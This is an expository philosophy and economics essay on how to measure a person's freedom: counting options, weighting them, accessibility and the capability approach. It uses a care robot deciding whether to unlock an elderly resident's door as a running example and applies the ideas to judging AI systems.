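In 1983 the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed this formula for a person's overall freedom:

*F* / (*F* + *U*)

*F* is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from doing, and *U* is the number that somebody does prevent. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, gives the example of Alex, who would like to visit a museum that opens only on weekdays. If we count days of the week, *F* is 5 and *U* is 2, so Alex's freedom to visit is 5/7, or about 0.71. Steiner includes *U* because *F* alone would miss differences like the one between Blue and Red in another of Huseynli's examples. Both are free to do 5,000 things, but other people prevent Red from doing 1,000 more, so Blue scores 1 and Red about 0.83.

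Steiner justifies the formula by saying that freedom should rise with *F* and fall with *U*. Cote objects that many other formulas have both features, including *F* − *U* and one by the philosopher Matthew Kramer, *F*² / (*F* + *U*). These formulas can rank people differently. Suppose Ann is free to do 10 things and nobody prevents her from doing anything, while Ben is free to do 100 things and others prevent him from doing 10. Ann is freer by Steiner's ratio, with 1 to Ben's 0.91, because the ratio gives the maximum score to anyone whom nobody obstructs, however little that person can do. Ben is much freer by the other two formulas, with 90 to Ann's 10 by subtraction and about 91 to 10 by Kramer's formula.

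This disagreement disappears if *F* + *U* is the same for everyone, because each formula then rises whenever *F* does. Ann and Ben's totals differ, at 10 and 110. A theorist could make the totals equal by using one list of possible actions for everyone and counting each action as either a freedom or an unfreedom for each person, but Kramer rejects that.

Even a formula that ranks people correctly by their freedom may not show how much freer one is than another. Carter thinks it can show this, because the physical extent of what someone can do is measurable in the ordinary way. Cote compares this reasoning to inferring well-being from income. Someone with 20 dollars has twice as much money as someone with 10, but needn't be twice as well off, even if well-being depends only on money. Similarly, a score of 0.8 needn't mean twice as much freedom as 0.4.

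### What counts as one action?

When the resident opens the front door, she turns a handle, lets in cold air, wakes the cat and breaks a promise to her daughter. On Alvin Goldman's theory, she performs a different action for each property of what she does. The list of properties may never end, in which case *F* would be infinite for everybody. Carter prefers Donald Davidson's theory, on which she performs only one action, a bodily movement that can be described in all these ways. Carter therefore counts bodily movements.

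This creates a new difficulty, because two people can be able to make the same movements with very different results. Carter therefore gives each movement a weight that depends on how much space and time its consequences would take up. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another can't, the first person's clap counts for more, in proportion to the region the avalanche covers. When two movements would lead to the same events, the shared region counts only once. A man who could fire the same shot with his left hand or his right has two ways of doing one thing. (Carter hopes that this rule will also stop near-identical options from inflating the total, which Cote disputes.)

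Consequences can continue indefinitely, so Carter includes only those that the best-informed person could foresee at the time, and adjusts for their probability. This is a practical limit rather than part of what freedom is, but it seems reasonable. Steiner remarks that a doctor can call a patient healthy without ruling out diseases that medicine has not yet discovered.

Space and time are also endlessly divisible. Walking to the gate involves passing through infinitely many positions, and each could be counted as a separate option. Carter proposes laying an imaginary grid over space and time, with equal cells smaller than any movement we care about. Michael Garnett objects that we have no basis for choosing the size of the cells apart from the wish to get a finite number. Huseynli thinks this hardly matters. A prisoner in a straitjacket who can move only a thumb is less free than a man who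 can move everything except a broken thumb, and the two would come out equal only if the cells were as big as a galaxy.

In closer cases, the ranking can depend on the unit we count. Suppose Alex's museum opens for one hour on each of five days, while Bea's opens for eight hours on each of four days. Counting days, Alex scores 5/7 and Bea 4/7. Counting hours, Alex scores 5/168 and Bea 32/168, which reverses the order. Counting minutes or seconds gives the same fractions as counting hours, so endless divisibility needn't prevent measurement. An hour is an eighth of eight hours, although we can divide both forever.

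Cote asks why, in that case, Carter counts at all, rather than simply measuring the whole region of space and time that a person and the effects of her actions could reach. That total would leave out which things she can combine. Suppose one resident can choose between the garden and the kitchen at two o'clock and again at three, while another can choose at two but must still be in the same place at three. Both can reach the same places at the same times, but the first has four possible paths and the second has only two.

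Carter also uses combinations to account for threats. A law that punishes an action with prison usually leaves people able to do it, but not able to do it and then do all the things that prison would prevent. Similarly, if the daughter will move her mother to a care home after one more night walk, her mother is still free to walk tonight and free to live at home next month, but she isn't free to do both.

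In Garnett's most awkward example for Carter, a resident is behind a door with a keypad lock and doesn't know the seven-digit code. Nobody prevents her from pressing any of the keys. On Davidson's theory, pressing the right keys and opening the door are the same action, so she must be free to open it. Huseynli accepts this but argues that if the resident gets one guess, her chance of success is one in ten million, so she is almost entirely unfree to leave.

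The answer sounds right, but it depends on the person's knowledge, which Huseynli's theory was supposed to exclude. Her chance of leaving is tiny because she doesn't know the code, and it would be just as tiny if she had chosen the code herself and forgotten it. Garnett prefers to treat ignorance explicitly as a limit on freedom. Huseynli objects that, on this view, someone who knows no Italian but utters a correct Italian sentence by chance has done something he wasn't free to do. Whichever of them is right, a robot assessing how free she is to leave has to find out whether she remembers the code.

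Carter doesn't expect anyone to measure all these regions in practice, and suggests proxies. One is the market value of a person's possessions and skills, since people with more money can generally do more. Carter would refine it by scoring people on a list of types of freedom and multiplying that score by the market value. Cote asks why the two should be multiplied, and objects that possessions already help determine how free someone is to travel, for example. The proxy fails for a simpler reason in the resident's case, because even if she owns a valuable house, its price has no bearing on whether she can get out of it.

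### Locks, landslides and bad knees

So far *U* has included only what other people prevent. Huseynli defends that restriction with the example of two drivers, one stopped by workers who have blocked the road and the other by a landslide. The drivers are equally stuck, but most theorists in the negative tradition say that the first is unfree to go on, while the second is merely unable to.

Huseynli thinks the difference matters because we can ask the workers, unlike a landslide, to justify the obstacle. They are answerable for it even if they have an excellent justification and are not to blame for anything. Steiner and Kramer require only that another person's action caused the obstacle, so that people with different moral views can agree on who is unfree. David Miller and Kristján Kristjánsson require that somebody be morally responsible for it. The two requirements can give different results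 for omissions. If snow has blocked the door and the robot could easily clear it but doesn't, Steiner and Kramer would not call the resident unfree, whereas Miller and Kristjánsson might.

Other philosophers, among them G. A. Cohen, Sen and Garnett, reject the distinction and equate freedom with ability, partly because they worry that "merely unable" makes poverty and disability sound unimportant. Huseynli correctly replies that calling something an inability doesn't settle what society should do about it. Poverty may count as unfreedom even on the narrower view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, other people will probably stop someone who tries to leave a shop with a jacket she can't pay for.

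The theorists who keep the distinction disagree about the driver at the landslide. Steiner, Carter and Huseynli hold a *bivalent* view, on which people are free to do whatever nobody prevents them from doing, whether or not they are able to. Kramer holds a *trivalent* view, on which people are free to do what they can do, unfree to do what others prevent them from doing, and neither free nor unfree to do the rest.

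A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose there are ten things the resident might do in the next half hour, six indoors and four outdoors, and all ten count equally. (Kramer would also give extra weight to valuable freedoms, which the table leaves out.)

| Situation | Bivalent view, *F*/(*F* + *U*) | Kramer's view, *F*²/(*F* + *U*) | Freedom as ability, *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is open and the path is clear | 10/10 = 1 | 100/10 = 10 | 10 |
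| Someone has locked the door | 6/10 = 0.6 | 36/10 = 3.6 | 6 |
| Snow blocks the door | 10/10 = 1 | 36/6 = 6 | 6 |

The bivalent score is the same for snow as for a clear path, which will seem absurd to anyone who wants to know what the resident can do. The ability score is the same for snow as for a lock, so it doesn't show whether another person obstructed her. Kramer's scores differ across all three situations, but only because he squares the numerator. With Steiner's original ratio, the snow would again score 6/6, or 1. In *Freedom Without Trimmings*, Carter and Steiner (2022) criticise Kramer for adjusting the formula to avoid such results.

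The bivalent view has its own counting problem. It implies that the resident is free to fly to Alpha Centauri, because nobody prevents her, and there are endless other impossible things that nobody prevents. Carter and Steiner respond by counting only options within the territory where some authority can enforce its rules. Huseynli similarly limits the count to the region where at least one person could obstruct another, which at present excludes Jupiter.

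A robot's designers needn't choose one column. They could keep separate records of what the resident is able to do and what other people prevent her from doing, rather than combine them into a single score. A history of events would not be enough for the second record. Huseynli, Carter and Kramer agree that a person is already unfree to do something if someone would stop her were she to try. If the robot would block the resident's way, it makes her unfree to go out even on nights when she sleeps until morning. So *U* depends on predictions of what people and machines would do.

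### The Pattanaik–Xu theorem

Economists have reached the counting view by a different route. They start from a person's *option set*, the mutually exclusive things she can choose among, and ask which of two option sets offers more freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu's *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) showed that only one ranking satisfies three plausible conditions. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, gives the conditions and a proof for finite sets. The notation *A* ~ *B* means that the two sets offer equal freedom, and *A* ≻ *B* means that *A* offers more.

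- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom: {*x*} ~ {*y*}. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had proposed this condition earlier.
- *Simple expansion monotonicity.* Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone: {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}.
- *Strong independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other. (This is a different condition from Arrow's independence.)

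The ranking must also be transitive, so that if *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, then *A* offers at least as much as *C*.

The no-choice condition makes all sets with one option equal. Sets with two options are also equal to each other, as {bed, kitchen} and {walk, garden} show. Since {bed} ~ {walk}, adding the kitchen to both gives {bed, kitchen} ~ {walk, kitchen}. Since {kitchen} ~ {garden}, adding the walk to both gives {walk, kitchen} ~ {walk, garden}. By transitivity, {bed, kitchen} ~ {walk, garden}. Any set of two options also ranks above any set of one, because {bed, kitchen} ≻ {bed} and {bed} ~ {walk}.

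The same reasoning applies to larger sets. We can turn any set into any other of the same size by swapping one option at a time. The two options in each swap offer equal freedom on their own, so by strong independence the sets remain equal when we add the other options to both. An additional option always increases freedom. For example, adding the walk to both sides of {bed, kitchen} ≻ {bed} gives {bed, kitchen, walk} ≻ {bed, walk}. Hence two sets offer equal freedom if they have the same number of options, and otherwise the larger set offers more, whatever the options are.

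Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle", and according to Cote they found the result absurd and later gave up some of the conditions that led to it. Because the three plausible conditions together entail counting, anyone who rejects counting must reject at least one of them. Sen rejects the no-choice condition. Suppose one person can only hop home on one leg and another can only walk home normally. Sen thinks it absurd to call them equally free if both would rather walk, but Cote is certain that two people with no choice are equally unfree. Others doubt strong independence, because a new option may add little freedom if it resembles one the person already has.

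Option sets also leave out the obstacles to a person's actions, which MacCallum's formula includes. The survey's example is a person who can't become a footballer, either because the state bars black players or because of a physical handicap. The option set is the same in both cases, so no ranking of option sets can reflect the greater loss of freedom under the ban, if it is greater.

### Counting at the locked door

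Suppose that with the door locked, the resident can stay in bed, sit in the kitchen or watch television. If the robot unlocks the door and stays behind, she can also go for a walk alone. If it unlocks the door but insists on coming, she can also go for a walk, but only with the robot. Pattanaik and Xu's ranking places these two responses equal, because each gives her four options. It places both below unlocking the door and letting her choose whether the robot comes, which gives her five. That is sensible enough, but if the robot keeps the door locked and offers her forty new films, she has 43 options, and counting ranks the locked house highest.

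Carter's measure avoids this. She would watch each film from much the same place, so the films overlap heavily and add little, whereas the lock excludes everything beyond the front step. But physical size is a poor guide to importance. Taking away the telephone she uses to chat to her sister would barely change the score, unless her calls tend to have large physical effects. Fencing off a big lawn she never uses would change it much more.

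The two methods also treat the daughter's arrangements differently. Let an option be a plan for a whole day that specifies, for each hour, whether the resident is in or out. If the robot always comes along, the resident has two possibilities in each of 24 hours, which makes 2²⁴ or about 16.8 million plans. If the door is locked for eight hours at night and she goes out alone by day, she has 2¹⁶ or 65,536 plans. If the robot will also accompany her by day when she asks, she has three possibilities in each of the 16 unlocked hours. That makes 3¹⁶ or about 43 million plans, more than she has when the robot always comes along. Which arrangement gives her more options therefore depends on whether the robot will accompany her on request, and on whether the person listing the options counted "out alone" and "out with the robot" separately.

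On Carter's measure, how the options are listed matters much less. The night lock keeps her from the whole outside world for a third of every day, whereas constant company closes off almost no space, because she could reach nearly all the same places with the robot as alone, and shared regions count once. By this measure, the robot should therefore leave the door open and follow her everywhere. She might well disagree, because she would lose the chance to be on her own, which the measure gives little weight because it adds hardly any space to what she can reach.

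## The view that options must be weighed by their worth

Counting options and measuring the space they take up both ignore what an option is like for the person who has it, so a resident who dislikes constant company and doesn't care for films can object to both methods. Critics of counting usually begin with a simpler example. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, consider a traveller who can reach her destination only in a blue car and another who can get there only by train. Neither has any choice, so we might call them equally free. If each is then also offered a red car, the first can choose the colour of her car, while the second can choose between driving and taking the train. Under Pattanaik and Xu's independence condition they are still equally free, because the same option was added to both sets. Most people would say that the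 traveller with the train has gained more.

There are several ways to repair the counting rule so that it agrees with them. Each needs information that counting does without.

### How different the options are

Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting options into as few groups of similar options as possible and counting the groups. The two cars then form one group. The resident's forty new films belong to the same group as what is already on her television, so they add nothing to the count, and the locked house no longer ranks highest. This method also requires a yes-or-no judgement about whether the options in each pair are similar.

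Bervoets and Gravel find a yes or no too crude. They ask instead for a ranking of pairs, from the most to the least dissimilar. Most biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon do, though few would agree that they differ exactly twice as much, which is the sort of information that some rival methods need. For ways of travelling between two towns, the ranking might be:

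1. walking and the train
2. walking and the car
3. the bicycle and the train
4. the bicycle and the car
5. the car and the train
6. the bicycle and walking

Their rule compares two sets of options by the most dissimilar pair in each. They prove that it is the only transitive rule that meets three conditions. First, sets of two options must rank by how dissimilar their two options are. Second, adding an option must never reduce diversity. Third, if a set is at least as diverse as every combination of two of three other groups, it must be at least as diverse as all three combined. They admit that the third condition is more open to dispute.

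The rule puts {walking, train} above {bicycle, car, train}, which is reasonable enough. But it also ranks the options of someone who can use all four means of transport as no more diverse than those of someone who can only walk or take the train. Bervoets and Gravel call this counterintuitive, and suggest breaking such ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pair, and so on.

A diversity ranking can reflect the resident's wish to be alone if its ranking of pairs counts a walk alone and a walk with the robot as very different. But the two walks are alike in route and exercise and differ only in solitude, so someone has to decide which of these features matters, and that is close to deciding what the options are worth to her.

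### What she would choose

Economists bring in worth more directly. If we know how a person ranks her options, we can value the whole set by its best option, since that is the one she will choose. Economists call this the *indirect utility* rule. Potoms and Lauwers (2012), in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, show its appeal with an example of Sen's. Suppose a person has twelve equally good options and somebody adds a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. If we count options, her freedom has grown, but under the indirect utility rule the set's value is unchanged because her best option is as good as before.

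Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, derives the rule from conditions similar to those behind counting. The important change is to the no-choice condition, which now ranks single options as the person ranks them instead of treating them as equal. This gives Sen's verdict on hopping and walking home.

Unfortunately, the rule also implies that a resident loses nothing if her door is locked on a night when she would rather stay in bed. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. The rule doesn't distinguish between Jill choosing engineering from a wide range of careers and being allowed no other career.

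Potoms and Lauwers soften this by counting the options that tie for best. The person with twelve equally good options then loses something if one of them disappears, and still gains nothing if execution is added as an option. But if she slightly prefers one of the twelve, the other eleven no longer count. Sen suggested a different compromise, in which set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if we can match each option in B with a separate option in A that is at least as good. This uses both the number and the quality of the options, but leaves some sets unranked. Foster reports that with five options and no ties between them, about 15 per cent of comparisons are left unranked.

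Foster has a more basic worry about all such mixtures. If we know for certain which option a person will take, why should the others be worth anything? Without an answer, adding a bonus for them seems ad hoc.

### What she might want

Foster's own answer is that people's future preferences are often unknown, even to themselves. Jill may expect to prefer engineering but suspect that she could come to prefer teaching. Having both careers open is then worth something to her, much as insurance is. Foster therefore starts from a list of preference orderings that the person might turn out to have. One set of options offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best option under every ordering on the list.

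This can show which set of options offers more freedom even when the orderings conflict completely. In another of Foster's examples, Kamala likes films with dancing and no fighting on some evenings, and the reverse on others. Of four films, *w* has the most dancing relative to fighting, then *x*, then *y*, then *z*. Her two moods rank the films in opposite orders, so she can't say once and for all that any film is better than another. Yet she has more effective freedom with {*w*, *z*} than with {*x*, *y*}, because her favourite of the four is *w* in one mood and *z* in the other.

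Which sets the rule can compare depends on the list of orderings. If the list contains only one ordering, the rule is the same as the indirect utility rule. If it contains every possible ordering, the rule can only establish that a set offers more freedom than a smaller set contained in it. To compare the remaining sets, Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each ordering a probability and comparing sets by the expected value of the best option. Foster notes that if every possible ordering is equally likely, Arrow's method can turn into counting options. So counting may be sensible for a robot that has no idea what the resident might want, but it ignores anything the robot does know about her.

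Somebody has to draw up the list. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, mention that it might describe different sides of one person, the preferences of everybody in her society, or all the preferences a reasonable person could have. These interpretations could easily give different results for a woman with dementia who has walked at night all her life, if most people would stay in.

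Puppe and Xu call an option *essential* if removing it from a set would reduce the freedom that the set offers. On one interpretation, an option is essential if it is the best in the set under at least one ordering on the list. To compare two sets, they pool all the options, identify those that are essential in the pool, and count how many of these each set contains. If someone has twelve better options, being executed at dawn is not essential and so is not counted.

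The rule ranks any two sets, but its rankings can form a cycle. Suppose the resident would always rather take a walk than watch any of three films, though on some evenings she would most like to take a bath, and on others to phone her sister. Each film would be her favourite on some evening if she couldn't go out.

- The three films beat {bath, call} by 3 to 2, because with no walk on offer all five options are essential.
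- {Bath, call} beats {walk} by 2 to 1, because all three are essential.
- {Walk} beats the three films by 1 to 0, because no film is essential once a walk is available.

A robot that followed this rule could exchange the films for the walk, the walk for the bath and the call, and the bath and the call for the films again, and according to the rule each exchange would increase her freedom. Puppe and Xu show that the rule avoids such circles only under very restrictive conditions. They conclude that it needs more information, such as how similar the options are or how strongly she prefers one to another.

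### How likely she is to manage it

All these rules treat an option as either in the set or out of it. Cote thinks this is a mistake, and gives the example of two students, Willy and Regina. Each evening both can work on job applications, logic problems or an essay, or go out drinking with friends. Both have resolved to work. Regina nearly always does, while Willy nearly always gives in and goes out. They have the same options, but Cote thinks Willy is less free because his work options are less *accessible* to him. An option's accessibility is the chance that a person will succeed in choosing it if she intends to. A set's size is then the sum of these chances, so an option she would succeed in choosing half the time counts as half an option.

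Taking an option away can therefore make someone freer. If Willy's friends leave town, he loses the chance to go drinking but becomes much more likely to finish his essay when he means to.

Theorists who count only obstacles created by other people may object that Willy's weak will is his own problem. Cote replies that others can exploit it. A company might use aggressive advertising to create cravings and then trigger them whenever it liked. This would surely interfere with its customers' choices, even if they could resist with enough effort. Another objection is that Willy is only free to *try* to work, as Regina is. But success is never quite certain, so on this view nobody is free to do more than try. Cote points out that people can try to do even impossible things, such as flying to a moon of Jupiter by flapping their arms.

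The same idea applies to the resident who doesn't know the code for the keypad lock. Leaving is an option for her, but a barely accessible one. It becomes much more accessible if she remembers the first four of the seven digits, because a single guess then has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Memory also affects whether she reaches the door, since she may get up to go for a walk and then forget why she stood up. A robot that puts her shoes by the door and reminds her of the walk makes an option she already has more accessible, without giving her a new one.

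### Six rankings of the same two sets

Suppose the resident's daughter lives in the next town. One weekend she can visit on foot or by train. Call these options *A*. The next weekend she can come by bicycle, car or train. Call these *B*. The dissimilarity of the pairs is as in the list above. Her preferences depend on the day:

- In a hurry: train, car, bicycle, walking.
- In fine weather: walking, bicycle, train, car.
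- With luggage: car, train, bicycle, walking.

Suppose also that she always does what she intends when there is no car to tempt her. When the car is outside, she cycles only 3 out of every 10 times she means to, and takes the train 5 out of every 10 times she means to.

| Rule | Extra input | Which set offers more? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | None | *B*, by 3 to 2 |
| Most dissimilar pair | A ranking of pairs | *A*, because walking and the train are the most dissimilar pair of all |
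| Best option | One preference ordering, here the hurried one | Neither; both contain the train |
| Effective freedom | All three orderings | No verdict; *A* is better in fine weather and *B* with luggage |
| Essential options | All three orderings | Neither, at 2 to 2; nobody needs the bicycle |
| Accessibility | A chance of success for each option | *A*, by 2 to 1.8 |

The best-option and essential-option rules both rank the two sets as equal, but for unrelated reasons, and a small change in the facts would break the tie. If the daughter knew she would have luggage, the best-option rule would favour *B*. An engineer who had only the list of options would have to count them, and would get the opposite answer from one who also knew about the daughter's weakness for driving.

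### Functionings and capabilities

These rules leave open what counts as an option. Sen's *capability approach* treats options as ways of living. A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as taking part in a strike or being well nourished. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use a standard example to explain why we need both concepts. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving have the same functioning, since neither is getting enough food, but only the person who is fasting could eat.

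A person can have a legal right to do something but lack the capability to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but no transport to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. Money isn't enough either, because people differ in what they can do with it. Capability theorists call the facts that explain these differences *conversion factors*. They can be personal, such as health or the ability to read, social, such as laws and customs, or environmental, such as climate and roads. A bicycle gives its owner a good deal of mobility in the Netherlands, but much less in a desert or if she can't ride it.

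Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, gives a simple formal version with two men, Shiva and Jack, who have the same income. Both are at home drinking coffee and would like to see a film at a cinema a mile away. Jack can walk there, but Shiva is disabled and could get there only at considerable cost. Suppose the coffee at home is worth 5 to each of them and the film 9, and the journey costs Shiva 3. Judged by their present situations, the two men are equal, at 5 each. Parikh instead values a person's capabilities by the best outcome he can reach, which gives 9 for Jack and 6 for Shiva. If the city then starts an accessible bus service that costs Shiva only 1 to use, his value rises to 8. Jack's stays at 9, so the bus is worth 2 to Shiva and nothing to Jack.

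This is the indirect utility rule applied to what people can do with their resources, and it has the same flaw. If both men preferred coffee at home to the film, the model would rate them equal, even though Jack could go out easily and Shiva couldn't.

Conversion factors can also be probabilities. Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, treat them this way in a planned simulation of homelessness policy in Barcelona. A person who owns a bicycle has some probability of being able to ride it, which may be 0 if the law forbids cycling, or between 0 and 1 if it often snows. This probability is close to Cote's accessibility, except that it covers laws and weather as well as strength of will from the start.

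Sen has always declined to give a fixed list of the capabilities that should count, because he thinks the choice depends on the purpose of the assessment and should be open to public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity, which includes freedom of movement and safety from violence; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, or being able to form an idea of a good life and plan for it; affiliation with others; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Nussbaum holds that a government must secure a threshold level of each for every citizen.

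At the locked door, a fall would threaten the resident's bodily health, the lock limits her bodily integrity, and a robot that overrules her leaves her less room for practical reason. Designers who follow the list have to consider all three, and can't treat forty films as compensation for the loss of any of them. But Ratti and Graves observe that it isn't clear where Nussbaum's thresholds lie. Without knowing that, a designer can't say whether locking the door only at night puts the resident below the minimum for free movement.

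### Measuring what people could have done

The best-known measure from this approach is the United Nations' Human Development Index, to which Sen contributed. It combines figures for health, education and income, which describe what people have achieved or own. This is much easier to record than what they could have achieved. But such data don't show whether a person who isn't eating is fasting or starving, or whether a retired couple stay at home by choice or because they can't get out.

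Health economists have tried to ask about opportunities directly. The ICECAP-A, a British questionnaire for adults, has five questions, which cover feeling settled and secure; love, friendship and support; independence; achievement and progress; and enjoyment and pleasure. Each question has four possible answers. For security, a person says whether she can feel settled and secure in all, many, a few or none of the areas of her life. The value of each answer comes from a survey in which members of the British public picked the best and worst features of imaginary lives. The five values add up to a score between 0 (no capability) and 1 (full capability).

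The wording refers to what a person is able to have, but her answer is still an estimate of options she may never have tried. A resident who has stopped going to the door may sincerely report that she is as independent as she wants to be. Adding the values also lets more enjoyment offset less independence, which someone who shares Nussbaum's view of thresholds should reject.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, took a more detailed approach to sources of advice on sexual and reproductive health. They worked out what eight of Nussbaum's ten capabilities would mean in this field, such as being able to seek care without embarrassment. They then studied how 12 people fared with a specialised chatbot, a general-purpose language model and a search engine. The tone of an answer, its format and the way it presented its sources each widened some people's options and narrowed those of others,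 depending partly on the user's profession, gender and familiarity with AI. The study is too small to show how common each effect is, but it does show that a single average rating for a chatbot can hide these effects.

### Judging AI systems by capabilities

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, made the most thorough attempt to state in mathematical terms what an AI system would have to do for someone's capabilities. They describe a person by her resources *x*, her own characteristics *c* and the conditions *s* of her society. A way of using the resources, *f*, turns these into a list of functionings:

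*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Her freedom *Q* is the set of all the lists *b* she could achieve by choosing different resources and ways of using them. Within *Q*, London and Heidari pick out two smaller sets. *Q*\* contains the lives that reach the threshold for each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. *M* contains the lives that are best by her own considered goals, in the sense that no other life open to her is at least as good for every goal and better for one. They don't combine the goals into a single number, because they don't want to assume that a loss in any part of a person's life can be offset by a gain in any other.

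They then set two conditions that any permissible action towards her must meet:

1. If *Q*\* contains any lives beforehand, it must contain at least one afterwards.
2. For every life in *M*, she must still be able to achieve one that is at least as good for each of her goals.

Suppose a woman cares about solitude and about her family, and can lead three lives that score (8, 3), (5, 7) and (4, 6) on these two goals. The life at (4, 6) is worse than (5, 7) on both goals, so *M* contains only (8, 3) and (5, 7). A robot that makes (4, 6) impossible doesn't violate condition 2. If its lock ends the night walks that (8, 3) depends on, it does violate the condition, even though (5, 7) remains and has the higher total. If it offers her new films that make possible only a life at (4, 5), she gains an option but *M* doesn't change. London and Heidari call such a benefit trivial, and give the example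 of a smart speaker that saves its owner from picking up a phone to play music. They count a benefit as meaningful only if it improves a person's basic capabilities or ability to pursue their own plans.

Condition 2 is much stricter than Condition 1, which allows someone to remove nearly all of a person's options as long as one decent life is left. Condition 2 may forbid too much. The more goals a person has, the less often one life is better than another on all of them, so with many goals almost every life belongs to *M* and almost any interference violates the condition.

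London and Heidari allow some interference for a person's own good. In their example, a man deep in conversation is about to board a train in the wrong direction, and a friend pulls him off it. They think this is justified if the friend knows what the man would choose given his own values, the man is missing some fact, there is no time to tell him, and the means are proportionate. A robot that knows about ice on the front step will seldom meet the third condition, because it can tell the resident. If she can't take the information in, she falls outside the main model, which assumes adults who are competent to decide. For people who aren't competent, London and Heidari point to the common standard that others should try to choose as the person would have chosen.

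They also say they don't intend anyone to program the model into a machine to automate compliance with it, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties for anyone who tries. They mean the model to give engineers and ethicists a shared vocabulary. Ratti and Graves likewise address the people who audit AI systems. They recommend that auditors ask which central capability a tool affects and which conversion factors determine whether its users will benefit.

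*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether language models can recognise those factors for themselves. It contains 400 requests for help from imaginary people in more than 80 regions, each of whom faces an obstacle that the message only hints at. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban might tell her to apply for an emergency visa. Another language model scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5 for understanding the situation and for giving advice the person could act on.

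Every model scored lower on usable advice than on understanding, by 24 per cent on average. The best, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice, and no other model reached 3.7 on the latter. Comparing the two scores assumes that a 4 on one scale is as good as a 4 on the other, so the gap should be read with some care. Comparing models on usable advice alone doesn't require that assumption, and those scores ranged widely, from 4.17 down to 1.51. No model averaged more than 3.1 on the safety of its advice.

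### Is it still freedom?

Carter objects that proposals to weight options by their worth measure something other than freedom. Cote largely agrees, and distinguishes the amount of freedom a person has from the value of that freedom to her. Someone with three wonderful options needn't be freer than someone with three mediocre ones, though she is better off. The objection applies most clearly to the indirect utility rule, which depends only on how good the best option is. It doesn't seem to apply to accessibility. Carter considered a similar idea and rejected it, arguing that we can't tell which desires get in a person's way without judging the value of her purposes. Cote answers that we need to know only what the person intends and how likely she is to do it.

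Sen often defines capabilities as opportunities to do *valuable* things, and Carter objects to this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of domestic violence, where researchers would have to ask whether husbands are able to beat their wives. That ability is important to the study but wouldn't count as a capability under Sen's definition. Parikh similarly observes that teaching someone to pick locks increases his capabilities and endangers householders. Some capability theorists therefore prefer to define a capability neutrally, as an opportunity to do anything, good or bad, and to select the capabilities that matter separately for each application.

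That would settle much of the disagreement about words. A defender of Sen could accept that the approach measures valuable opportunities, and add that these are what we should care about when we decide how to treat people. But a moral algorithm that uses such a measure has to keep track of which considerations the measure already includes. Suppose the robot gives a night walk a low value because the resident might fall, and infers that locking the door takes little freedom from her. If it then weighs that small loss against the risk of a fall, it counts that risk twice.

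## The view that rights, consent and intention are inputs of their own

A robot that counts the risk of a fall only once can still leave out what many people would regard as the main facts about the locked door. Suppose it refuses to open the door on two nights. On both nights the front step is icy, the resident is equally upset, and she has the same options left. On Monday the robot refuses because of the ice. On Tuesday it refuses because the care company wants fewer night-time call-outs, and it would have refused even without the ice. No measure of well-being or options can distinguish the two refusals, because they affect her well-being and her options in the same way.

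Other pairs of cases work the same way. The robot may turn the key itself, or find the door already locked and leave it locked. The resident may have agreed to the lock, or her daughter may have agreed without asking her. The resident may have lost the use of her garden because she sold it to a neighbour, or because the neighbour moved the fence. People who let such differences change their verdict are usually *deontologists*, who think we have duties and rights that don't derive from the goodness of the results.

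Ng would reply that these facts are only a guide to consequences, since a company that gets away with Tuesday's refusal will probably treat other people the same way. That may explain part of our reaction. But rights and preferences can also conflict within a single case, whatever happens later.

### Two readers and one book

A common objection to majority voting is that it lets a majority overrule someone about a private matter. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from this objection and showed that even unanimous preferences can conflict with liberty.

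The proof keeps two of Arrow's conditions. The rule must handle any preferences, and it must follow unanimous ones (the Pareto condition). The proof also requires that at least two people each be *decisive* over at least one pair of alternatives, meaning that society ranks the pair as that person does. The alternatives in each pair are meant to differ only in something private to that person, such as the colour of her bedroom walls.

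In the standard example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Either nobody reads it (*a*), Prude reads it (*b*), or Lewd reads it (*c*). Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it, so he ranks *a* over *b* over *c*. Lewd most wants Prude to read it and least wants it to go unread, so he ranks *b* over *c* over *a*.

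1. *a* and *b* differ only in whether Prude reads the book. He prefers not to, so society ranks *a* above *b*.
2. *c* and *a* differ only in whether Lewd reads it. He prefers to, so society ranks *c* above *a*.
3. Both men prefer *b* to *c*, so society ranks *b* above *c*.

Hence *a* is above *b*, *b* is above *c*, and *c* is above *a*. Whatever society chooses, it should have chosen something else.

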